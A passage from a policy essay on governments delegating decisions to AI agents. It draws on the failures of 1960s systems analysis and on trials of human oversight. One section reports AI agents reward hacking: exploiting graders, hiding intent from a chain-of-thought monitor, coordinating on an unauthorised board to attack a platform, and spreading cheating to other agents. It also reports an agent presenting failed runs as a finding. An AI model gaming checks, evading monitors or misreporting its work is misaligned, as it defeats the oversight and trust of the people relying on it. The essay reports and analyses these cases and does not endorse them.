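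A second DOGE tool looked for regulations to repeal. *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* (The Washington Post, July 2025) describes a presentation that proposed using the tool on about 200,000 regulations and eliminating half of them. The housing department had already used it on more than 1,000 sections in under two weeks. An employee there said it sometimes misread the law and marked regulations as going beyond a statute when they didn't.

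Better models would fix many of these mistakes. A 2026 model can read a whole contract and would probably get its value right. But better models wouldn't fix the target of eliminating half of all regulations, which officials set before anyone had examined what the regulations did. An accurate tool would reach that target faster, but the number of regulations repealed, though easy to count, doesn't show whether people are better off without them.

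Some AI tools that make recommendations apply a policy that politicians have already chosen. FedScoop reports that one part of the health department uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programs. The software lets a few officials apply the policy to far more documents than they could read, and its mistakes can be just as widespread.

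### Rules drafted by machine

A draft can contain policy choices, even though drafting looks like the safest use of AI. ProPublica's *Government by AI?* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write regulations. A presenter told staff Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a rule didn't have to be perfect or even very good, only "good enough."

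Suppose a model drafts a safety rule that requires a company to inspect its equipment every 12 months. A careful expert might have chosen six. If a busy official doesn't change the number, the model has in effect chosen the policy, although the department would list this use of AI as drafting.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious official plan. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* (April 2026), the prime minister promises to move half of the federal government's sectors and services to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The agents would also evaluate results and make improvements in real time. The first phase is more ordinary and covers services to businesses and the public, according to Dubai Media Office. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that 17 partners had joined the project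 by late November, but there is no independent evidence yet of how much the agents decide.

The government will judge ministers partly by how quickly they adopt the technology. Speed of adoption is a proxy for better government, and it is easy to satisfy. A minister could raise the share of converted services by starting with many small ones, or by giving decisions to agents that aren't ready to make them.

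The UAE also wants AI to help write its laws up to 70 percent faster, as Dubai Media Office announced in 2025. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, a law firm's summary of the government's white paper, describes a system that would draft laws for human review and then track each law's effects against set measures. Policymakers could use the results to make "local adjustments". The system would be optimizing policy if officials ever let it make those adjustments itself, but the government has ruled that out, at least for now. In UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), the Cabinet's secretary-general says that authority "must always remain firmly human." Three months later, the prime minister promised autonomous decision-making, which is hard to reconcile with that statement unless the promise applies only to routine services.

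Two widely discussed publications also offer plans more than evidence. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) is a guide to where agents might be most useful and which risks governments should manage first. *The Agentic State* (2025), whose lead author is Estonia's former chief information officer, Luukas Ilves, describes a future with agents throughout public administration, including in policymaking.

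### New York's fire department, half a century later

The New York City Fire Department is again working with outside researchers on models of emergency response. Columbia University's *Columbia and FDNY Work to Improve Emergency Response Across NYC* (2026) describes a partnership that began in 2019 and mainly concerns ambulances. In December 2020 the department adopted new routing strategies that saved one minute and 24 seconds on about one ambulance response in ten. If the other trips didn't change, the average saving across all responses was about eight seconds. The researchers also helped the department send patients to hospitals with free beds during the pandemic and match the number of 911 operators to demand.

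The next tools will help assign ambulances as calls come in. A five-year project that began in 2025 will also build a "digital shadow", a simulation fed by the department's operational data, so that managers can test changes before making them. Carter and Ignall built their fire simulation for the same purpose in 1970.

The new work has some advantages over the old. It doesn't involve choosing which firehouses to close, and a slow ambulance is unlikely to cause more heart attacks, whereas a slow fire engine might let a fire spread to the next building. The department can also see within weeks whether trips have become shorter. But the published results come from the partners themselves and are still measured in minutes. The announcement gives no figures on how many more patients survived.

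### A tax schedule learned by trial and error

Researchers have let AI choose much more policy than governments have, but only in simulations and games. The best-known example is *The AI Economist* (2022) by Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues, most of them at the software company Salesforce. It simulates a small economy in which a few workers, usually four, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Some workers earn more per house than others, and all work takes effort. Each worker is a program that learns to earn as much as it can with as little effort as possible.

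Another program sets the income tax. At the start of each tax year it chooses a rate for each of seven income brackets, and the workers share the revenue equally. Over millions of steps, the workers learn to respond to the taxes and the tax program learns from their responses. This partly answers Lucas's objection that people behave differently under a new policy, since the workers relearn their behavior whenever the taxes change. They also learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income.

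The tax program's score was total income multiplied by a measure of equality, which is 0 if one worker has everything and 1 if all have the same. Its schedule scored about 16 percent higher than one based on a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The choice of score matters a great deal, as some invented numbers show:

| Tax | Total income | Equality | Income × equality | Income × equality² |
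|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.4 | 400 | 160 |
| Moderate | 850 | 0.6 | 510 | 306 |
| High | 600 | 0.8 | 480 | 384 |

No tax produces the highest total income, the moderate tax does best on the researchers' score, and the high tax does best if equality is given more weight. The program can't determine which of these scores a country should use.

The simulated workers can't emigrate, hide income from the tax office or vote. In an earlier version of the study, people recruited online played a simplified form of the game. The learned taxes then balanced equality and income about as well as Saez's formula, losing most of the advantage they had with simulated workers.

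### Letting players vote on the goal

Raphael Koster, Jan Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tried to avoid choosing the score their AI system would maximize themselves. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), four players received unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided it among the players. The researchers trained the AI system on simulated players, which imitated people from earlier games, to find the rule that would win the most votes.

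Suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while three others have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund of 11 grows to 17.6. Three simple rules would divide it very differently:

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| By amount contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| By share of own money contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The last rule seems certain to win the vote by three to one. But the rich player has put in 5 coins and received 2.5, so he may contribute less in the next round, which would leave less for everybody. The AI's rule had to win votes and keep players contributing. It rewarded players mainly for the share of their own money they contributed, and gave very little to anyone who contributed less than about half. When real players compared it with standard alternatives, most preferred it.

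Votes are also a proxy, since a majority may vote for a rule that treats a minority badly. Koster and colleagues discussed this danger and said they were not arguing for government by AI. Still, their experiment made people's judgment of the results part of the goal, which neither the New York fire models nor the AI Economist did.

### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

An optimizer needs to predict how people will respond to an untried policy. The workers in the AI Economist are too simple for that, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues used language models to simulate up to 100 workers with backgrounds based on census data, and had another model propose their taxes. The proposed taxes beat Saez's formula in the simulation, but this is useful to a government only if the simulated workers respond as real ones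 would.

Some of the evidence is impressive. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions as that person. The model matched participants' answers 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80 percent of her answers, the model would match about 68 percent of them.

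*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, found much weaker results across a wider range of tests. It ran 19 studies on real Americans and on simulated versions of them built from detailed earlier surveys. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and their simulated version's answers was only about 0.2. The two results are less contradictory than they look. If 80 percent of people support a policy, a model that always predicts "support" will be right 80 percent of the time without distinguishing supporters from opponents.

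Peng and colleagues also found that simulated people varied less than real ones, and that the simulations worked better for people who were educated, well paid and politically moderate. Antipoverty programs mostly serve people with less money and education.

Newer language models may imitate ordinary people better, but greater intelligence doesn't guarantee it. *SimBench* (2025), by Tiancheng Hu and colleagues, found that larger models were generally better at predicting how groups of people would answer. But the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant made it worse on questions where people disagree, which are common in politics.

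Policymakers also need to know how large a response will be. In a 2024 study of 70 survey experiments, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. That makes it good at ranking treatments, but it tended to exaggerate how big the effects were. A version of Saez's formula shows why this matters. The top tax rate that raises the most revenue is

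top rate = 1/(1 + a × e)

Here *a* describes how incomes are distributed at the top, and *e* is the percentage by which top incomes rise when people keep 1 percent more of each extra dollar. With *a* at 1.5 and *e* at 0.25, the best rate is 73 percent. If simulated people respond twice as strongly as real ones, *e* will appear to be 0.5 and the best rate 57 percent. The simulation could correctly predict that higher taxes reduce reported income and still lead the government to set the rate 16 percentage points too low.

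Jessica Hullman and colleagues argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) that a general resemblance between simulated and real answers is not enough to support a firm conclusion about cause and effect. They say researchers should also collect some real answers to the same question and use them to correct the simulated ones. This could make surveys and small experiments much cheaper, but it is harder to apply to a new tax or benefit, because there are no real responses until a government tries the policy on some people.

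## How do AI agents differ from the analysts of the 1960s?

Like RAND's analysts in the 1960s, an AI agent doesn't know how people will respond to an untried policy, but it starts far ahead of them in most other respects. An old failure still matters if its cause is present when governments use AI and better analysis wouldn't remove that cause.

### Analysts and data

The shortage of analysts has eased the most. In 1970, the Civil Service Commission listed 563 senior civil servants associated with program analysis, according to Banfield's *Policy Science as Metaphysical Madness*. An agency can now run that many AI agents at once. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Anthropic's new model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. But that standard leaves out work with other people, where some of the trouble with PPBS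 arose. The analysts Havens described could calculate well enough but shut out the budget staff.

Data have improved less evenly. An agent with access to the ledgers could probably work out in an afternoon how much federal aid New York received, which nobody could establish for Mayor Lindsay. But no agent can recover facts that nobody wrote down, such as how Head Start centers chose among children in 1966. Majone and Quade wrote in *Pitfalls of analysis* that systems analysts' data, tools and theories were often "inadequate or untested". AI has transformed the tools, but a theory about how to help poor children still has to be tested on children, which takes years however fast the agent works. Agencies still have the same reasons to slant the information they release, and they can now use AI agents to prepare it.

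### Memos and complaints

The New York fire simulation took data from punch cards and could not use written text, so Kirby's memo about fire and decay in the South Bronx could not change any number in the model. An AI agent could read the memo, along with every complaint, inspection note and court ruling on file, and tell officials that experienced people were worried about something the model left out. This is probably the biggest improvement AI would make on the models of the 1960s.

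Complaints are a biased sample, however. Suppose a service cut harms 1,000 people in each of two neighborhoods, and 10 percent of them complain to the city in the first but only 2 percent in the second. An agent that measured harm by counting complaints would conclude that the first neighborhood had suffered five times as much. It could correct for this if it knew how likely people in each neighborhood were to complain, but the city would have to run a survey to find out. And once people learn that an agent counts complaints, organized groups will send more of them and use AI to write them.

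### Responses and goals

Feedback is harder to fix than omitted outcomes. An agent could easily rewrite Kolesar's formula so that the alarm rate rises when a company closes. It would also need to know by how much, and only past closings can show that. Suppose that fires in a neighborhood typically rise or fall by about 30 percent over two years for reasons that have nothing to do with fire companies. With *m* closings to study and plenty of similar neighborhoods for comparison, the margin of error in percentage points is roughly

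margin = 2 × 30/√m

An estimate based on the six fire companies that New York disbanded in 1972 would have a margin of error of about 24 points, so even a perfect analyst could not distinguish a 10 percent increase in fires from no increase. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take 36 closings. An agent might find better comparison neighborhoods or add closings from other cities, and either would help. But if nobody has tried anything like the proposed policy, the agent has no responses to learn from.

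Better analysis helps least when people disagree about the goal. Wildavsky (1967), in *PPBS*, distinguished "pure efficiency", meeting a fixed objective as cheaply as possible, from "mixed efficiency", in which the analyst changes the objective to fit the available money. Suppose a city asks an agent for a plan to get an ambulance to every emergency within eight minutes for $10 million, and the agent finds that this would cost $30 million. It might propose ten minutes for everyone, or eight minutes everywhere except the outskirts. Both are reasonable compromises, but they hurt different people. An analyst in 1967 might have made a few such choices a year, which gave an official time to notice them, whereas an agent that revises its plans every day could make hundreds.

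Some other causes of failure are also likely to persist. An agent should recognize a regression artifact, since statisticians have written about the problem for decades, but recognizing it doesn't supply the missing admission records. Better analysis also wouldn't stop officials from using a study to justify a decision they have already made, and a more impressive study may even make their justification more convincing.

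| Cause of the old failures | Present when governments use AI? | Would better analysis remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few analysts | Hardly | Yes |
| Missing data | Partly | Only if someone kept records |
| Outcome omitted | Yes | Often, but people must still decide how much it counts |
| Feedback ignored | Yes | Where data show how people respond |
| Strategic response | Yes | Partly, since the people gaming a measure can use AI too |
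| Faulty evaluation | Yes | Partly |
| Disputed goals | Yes | No |
| Analysis not used | Less often, if agents act directly | No |
| Political cover | Yes | No |

### When the analyst games the measure

In the 1960s, the people who gamed a measure were usually the people being evaluated, such as army officers and teaching contractors. An AI agent that does the work may game the measure too. Researchers call this reward hacking, earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

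The evaluation group METR documented several cases of AI models cheating on tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 model was asked to make a calculation run faster, but it found the answer the scoring program had already computed and returned that instead. o3 cheated in about 30 percent of attempts on a set of research tasks where it could see the scoring code, and in below 1 percent on a larger set where it generally could not. The designers of the Hamlet Evaluation System had hidden its weights from the advisers to prevent similar gaming.

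Penalizing an agent for cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. In another 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a second model check an agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating, and it caught a good deal. When they also used this monitor to penalize the agent during training, the agent kept cheating under strong optimization but stopped writing about its intentions.

Cheating among groups of agents became a practical problem in 2026. That July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the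 bad behavior seems to have spread from agent to agent, but it isn't clear how strong this effect was, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

tbreak, a technology news site, describes a similar episode at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents were proving theorems and sharing what they learned. They had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. With the help of that trick, they cleared the other 34 problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents objected, and some of them filed complaints, but they had no means of stopping the others.

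### A test that no correct program can pass

In incidents like these, it is hard to tell whether agents influence one another or share the same tendencies. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) separated these possibilities in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program and could check it against some tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test cases, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected wrong answer.

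Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' work and varied its contents. These results come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

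The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. About a third of the agents that saw the cheats copied them anyway, perhaps because they could still learn from the record how to pass the test.

Some agents cheated without seeing an example of cheating. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and weren't told this. An official who tells an agent how its work will be scored may therefore unintentionally encourage it to cheat.

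Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one that always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task. It also depended on the model. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, accounted for about 80 percent of the agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

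A benefits office differs from a programming test in ways that could make cheating either rarer or more common. Vaid's agents could not pass without cheating, but most government tasks can be done honestly. Officials do sometimes set targets that nobody can meet honestly, and Robodebt's planned savings may have been one. Developers train models heavily on programming tasks that a computer scores, which might make cheating more common in code than in work on housing policy. But someone who reads a cheating program can usually see what it does, whereas if an agent reduces the welfare caseload by making the application form harder to complete, people may not even agree that it cheated.

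There is little direct evidence from government work. Even GDPx, a new benchmark covering 11 professional fields, leaves it out. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say they chose the fields where they expect the most advanced models to have the greatest effect.

### Work that nobody can score automatically

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the answer, and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. If they are right, agents will get better at maximizing whatever score officials choose without improving as much at choosing the score. In Boston, for example, agents would improve more at planning bus routes, a largely verifiable task, than at deciding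 when schools should open.

Much of their evidence comes from a study that two of them helped to lead. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing for its experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the results, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

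The agents also had AI systems review their drafts. These reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A government agency that tells an AI agent to fix a weak evaluation might likewise get the same evaluation with more caveats. The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But a second run of one project, with a different model, failed in much the same way.

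Newer models have similar trouble with ordinary office work. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how the research group Epoch AI tested six of them on its own staff's tasks. None met the standard for an employee on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against it and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in an agent that judged its own policies.

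In an earlier round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and limited them to so little text that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. The Westinghouse researchers may have made the same kind of error when they mistook the result of a poor comparison for an effect of Head Start.

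Performance on open-ended work is improving, though. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tracks how often AI completes real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The best rate rose from 2.5 percent to 15.8 percent with Fable 5, a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Part of the gap may therefore close with time. Agents can learn to design a better experiment or notice a broken one, and no known limit prevents them from matching people at both, but more skill would not settle a question on which people want different things.

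### Understanding what people meant

Optimists think capable agents will make written metrics less important. A metric captures very little of what its author wants. Hitch's yacht designers could exploit the handicap formula because it omitted what a good boat was for. A language model has learned from a vast amount of writing about what people value and why. If asked for the tactical aircraft that can deliver the most bombs, it could identify the B-52 as the wrong answer and request details of what the aircraft had to do. The formal results on proxies mostly assume a fixed objective, so they apply less directly to an agent that treats its instructions as evidence of what somebody wants.

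*GPT-6 Astra* makes part of this case. It describes OpenAI's model as markedly better at understanding users' intentions and restraining itself, so that people can delegate to it with more confidence, but OpenAI was advertising its own product. Vaid's results for Claude Opus 5.5 are better evidence because they come from an outside researcher and show a model refusing to exploit a bad measure. A contractor in Texarkana with the same habits would have told the school district that its test was a poor basis for payment.

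However, a model that can identify what people want may still not act on it. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating solutions had followed the user's intentions, o3 answered no every time. A model's interpretation of a goal is also harder to inspect than a formula. Boston's parents could read the proposed school times and object, and a court could examine Robodebt's averaging, but nobody can check in advance everything an agent takes "a fair schedule" to mean.

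An agent must also identify whose intentions to follow. If Australia had used a perfectly obedient agent, it might have correctly inferred that senior officials wanted the savings and did not want to hear about the law. The optimists' case is therefore strongest where people share a goal and have merely described it badly. In kidney exchange, for example, any doctor would have agreed that completed transplants mattered more than planned ones.

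### From advice to action

Greater confidence in AI will encourage governments to delegate more. Radin's *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* describes the early expectation that analysts would work at the top of each organization and serve its senior executives. Their work ended in a memorandum, which the executive could ignore and often did. An AI agent with access to a payment system can cut off a benefit without persuading anyone. As of 2026, governments mostly use AI for advice and paperwork, so this difference still lies largely in what they plan to do.

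Delegation also speeds things up. The number of people a bad rule harms is roughly

wrong decisions = decisions per week × error rate × weeks until someone stops it

Robodebt went from about 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 notices a week. If 5 percent of decisions are wrong and nobody notices for a year, the slower process makes about 1,000 mistakes and the faster one makes 52,000. If officials stop the faster one after a week, it makes only 1,000. Speed is therefore most dangerous when decisions take effect quickly but their consequences appear slowly, as in preschool education.

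### One mistake in many agencies

PPBS differed so much from agency to agency that one agency's mistake rarely became everyone's. AI could change that, because many agencies may rely on the same few models. Suppose each of 50 states asks its own analyst to write a rule for checking benefit claims, and each analyst has a 4 percent chance of making a serious mistake. On average, two states will get it wrong, and they can compare their results with the other 48. If all 50 states use one model with the same 4 percent chance, the average is still two, but the states will either all get it right or all get it wrong. If they all get it wrong, no state will look unusual, so the mistake could last longer. It would be easier to correct, though, since one repair could serve all 50.

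Using models from different companies may help less than expected. Toloka, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations, tested how well agents follow business policies. It reports in *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* that when two models from different laboratories failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71 percent of the time, against a baseline of 30 percent. A government that had one model check another's work would miss some of these shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, found a similar pattern across hundreds of models, and the larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors. More capable models may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

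### Friction as protection

Civil servants went on budgeting as before, which kept PPBS from doing much good but may also have prevented some harm. If a department had automatically moved money to the top option in its 1960s health ranking, it would have spent heavily on persuading people to wear seat belts, the option with the weakest evidence.

Whether such resistance protects people depends on what it blocks. Suppose analysts propose twelve reforms. Eight would each do 10 units of good, and the other four would each do 25 units of harm.

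| What the agency adopts | Good done | Harm done | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 80 | 100 | −20 |
| A random half | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| Four good reforms and one harmful one | 40 | 25 | +15 |

Even random resistance helps here, because the average reform does harm. If the harmful reforms each did only 10 units of harm, adopting everything would yield a net benefit of 40 units, and the selective agency would get only 30. Resistance is therefore most valuable when some proposals could go very badly and the people resisting can tell which ones.

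The historical evidence on whether resistance limits harm is mixed. New York's firefighters fought the closings, but their union also blocked schedules that would have put more crews on duty when most fires happened. They were protecting their jobs and working hours, which sometimes also protected residents. For PPBS, nobody seems to have compiled a list of harmful recommendations that agencies stopped, so the claim that resistance limited its harm is plausible but unproven.

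Institutions can resist new methods for a long time. When the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and ocean agency, later revived program budgeting, the results were similar to those of earlier attempts. According to *NOAA's Resurrection of Program Budgeting*, the system clarified goals and improved communication between divisions, but it took a lot of time, struck some people as hostile to the agency's scientific mission, and had little effect on where the money went. Kapoor and colleagues also expect human and organizational change to limit how quickly AI has effects, and they think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform.

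That expectation may hold for society as a whole but not for a particular agency. Civil servants could stall PPBS because it relied on them to fill in the forms, supply the figures and move the money. An agent that can do all three depends much less on their cooperation. Even with Robodebt's much simpler software, Australia was able to take most of the staff out of the process.

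## Which safeguards does the record support?

When civil servants can no longer slow a bad plan by stalling, governments have to replace that check deliberately. Each of the usual safeguards addresses some causes of failure and misses others.

| Safeguard | Causes it can address | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with a comparison group | Faulty evaluation, ignored feedback | Effects that appear only at full scale or after many years |
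| Measures used only for checking | Omitted outcomes, strategic response | Outcomes that nobody thought to measure |
| Limit on distance from present policy | Ignored feedback, untested extremes | Slow harm within the limit |
| Independent evaluation | Faulty evaluation, political cover | Officials who ignore the results |
| Human review of each decision | Errors in individual cases | Errors that the reviewer can't see |
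| Notice, appeal and reversal | Errors in individual cases, unlawful rules | People who never appeal |

### Trying a policy before expanding it

Donald Campbell made the classic case for trials in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969). One of his examples was Connecticut, where 324 people died on the roads in 1955. The governor cracked down on speeding, and when deaths fell to 284 the next year, he credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. Campbell found that deaths had often risen and fallen sharply in earlier years. The governor had acted after an unusually bad year, so deaths would probably have fallen anyway.

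Campbell thought officials avoided honest tests because they had already promised that a reform would work. He wanted them to commit to solving the problem instead, so that they could admit a failure and try something else. Rivlin also argued for experiments, to find out which methods of teaching or treating people worked best. She didn't expect analysis to show whether curing cancer would do more good than teaching poor children to read.

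A recent trial shows how easily an agency using AI could repeat the governor's mistake. Magesh, Martin and colleagues built Colorado's unemployment agency a tool that drafts follow-up questions to workers and employers (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). Eight staff members worked on old claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, and all eight called it useful. Reviewers who didn't know the source of the questions preferred the tool's own drafts to those the agency had originally sent, by 54 percent to 31 percent.

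Staff who had the tool wrote no better questions than staff working without it during the trial, and they saved an average of four seconds. The staff without it also beat the original questions, by 56 percent to 26 percent. Without this comparison, most agencies would have bought the tool. The trial had no backlog, and people may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study. The tool might still help in a crisis, when an agency is full of new staff. Magesh and colleagues favor expanding such systems in stages.

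Trials can also mislead when a policy helps some people at the expense of others. Suppose 200 people are competing for 100 jobs, and half the applicants get help with their applications. If 60 of those with help and 40 of those without it find jobs, the program seems to raise employment by 20 percentage points, although it has created no jobs. An ordinary trial would not detect this. To test for it in France, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and three colleagues varied the share of young job seekers who were offered help in each of 235 areas. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), they found that the gains came partly at the expense of people without help, and that the program had very little net benefit.

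### Measures the system never optimizes

The child-protection trial in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2025) is good evidence for keeping a separate measure to check a tool's results. The tool's risk score predicted whether a child would enter foster care. The agency helps make that decision, so a score could look accurate just by predicting the agency's habits. Grimon and Mills judged the results by statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have. Children whose cases came with a score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

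Campbell's law also applies to measures used as checks, so managers' budgets shouldn't depend on them. Outsiders should collect the data and keep the details from managers and the AI agent, so that neither can game the measures.

Direct evidence also supports having outsiders do the evaluation. In *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (2020), Rebecca Wolf and colleagues compared studies of educational programs in a federal database. Studies that developers conducted or paid for found substantially larger benefits than independent studies did.

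The evidence for limiting how far a system may move from present policy comes mostly from software. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimized language models against a proxy for a known score. As the models moved further from their starting point, the true score first rose and then fell. No comparable experiment exists for governments, but Robodebt suggests what a limit could do. If a rule had let the department no more than double its 20,000 cases in the first year, it would have stopped at 40,000, the number of notices it later sent every two weeks.

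The limit should apply to the total change as well as to each adjustment. An agent that may adjust a budget by 3 percent a month can raise it by 43 percent in a year. A limit also does little good unless someone examines the results before lifting it.

### Can officials catch a machine's mistakes?

Governments rely on human review more than on any other safeguard. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require it in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). The evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight these policies require. As a result, the promise of review makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies blame the reviewer when an algorithm fails. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve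 the plan.

Newer experiments mostly support his first point. For *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits hard multiple-choice questions about food stamps. Some saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers controlled.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
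| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but its wrong suggestions made them less accurate. On questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, they got about 18 percent right, compared with 38 percent for those with no chatbot. The drop was largest on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered alone. Caseworkers also had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was, and the correlation between their estimates and its actual accuracy was 0.04. They therefore followed bad advice and rejected a lot of good advice, which is why their accuracy leveled off at 76 percent.

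A little arithmetic shows when review makes decisions worse. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that they spoil, then

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose reviewers correct 40 percent of errors but also make 3 percent of correct decisions wrong. If a system gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, reviewers fix 80 errors and introduce 24, so review helps. If a better system gets only 50 wrong, they fix 20 and introduce about 28, so the agency would make fewer mistakes without review. As AI improves, reviewers have to be more selective about which decisions they change for review to reduce errors.

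Reviewers may also fail when an agency most needs them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 professionals in personnel and banking choose between applicants. Some got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that used them. The professionals were told which kind of AI they had, but they followed both kinds equally often. In interviews, some said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

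Expertise or training may help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice from an AI in 9 percent of trials, while US Army cadets at West Point did so in 3.9 percent. But cadets differ from the public in many ways, so their training may not explain the difference.

The child-protection trial is the best evidence on the other side. Social workers did not follow the score mechanically. The score summarized a family's history but did not use the new allegation, which the workers had just heard read aloud. The workers decided in teams of about five and had time to discuss each case. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. This comparison comes from modeling, because the law did not allow them to test the score without people.

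People therefore seem most useful when they have information the system lacks, and least useful when their only task is to spot its errors. An AI agent that reads the whole case file removes much of that advantage, though a caseworker who visits a family would still learn things that aren't in the file.

Human review also depends on reviewers' working conditions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a tool called Avola, whose entry in an algorithm register emphasizes that the caseworker has the final say. A staff member pointed out that the entry could not show the pressure on that caseworker, who may be short of time and may have to justify disagreement in writing for other staff to check. Agreeing takes no such effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and making sure that overriding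 the system doesn't hurt their careers. An agency could also plant such cases in reviewers' daily work to measure how many they miss. If they miss 70 of 100, the agency has evidence that their approval is a weak safeguard.

### Why a high benchmark score says little

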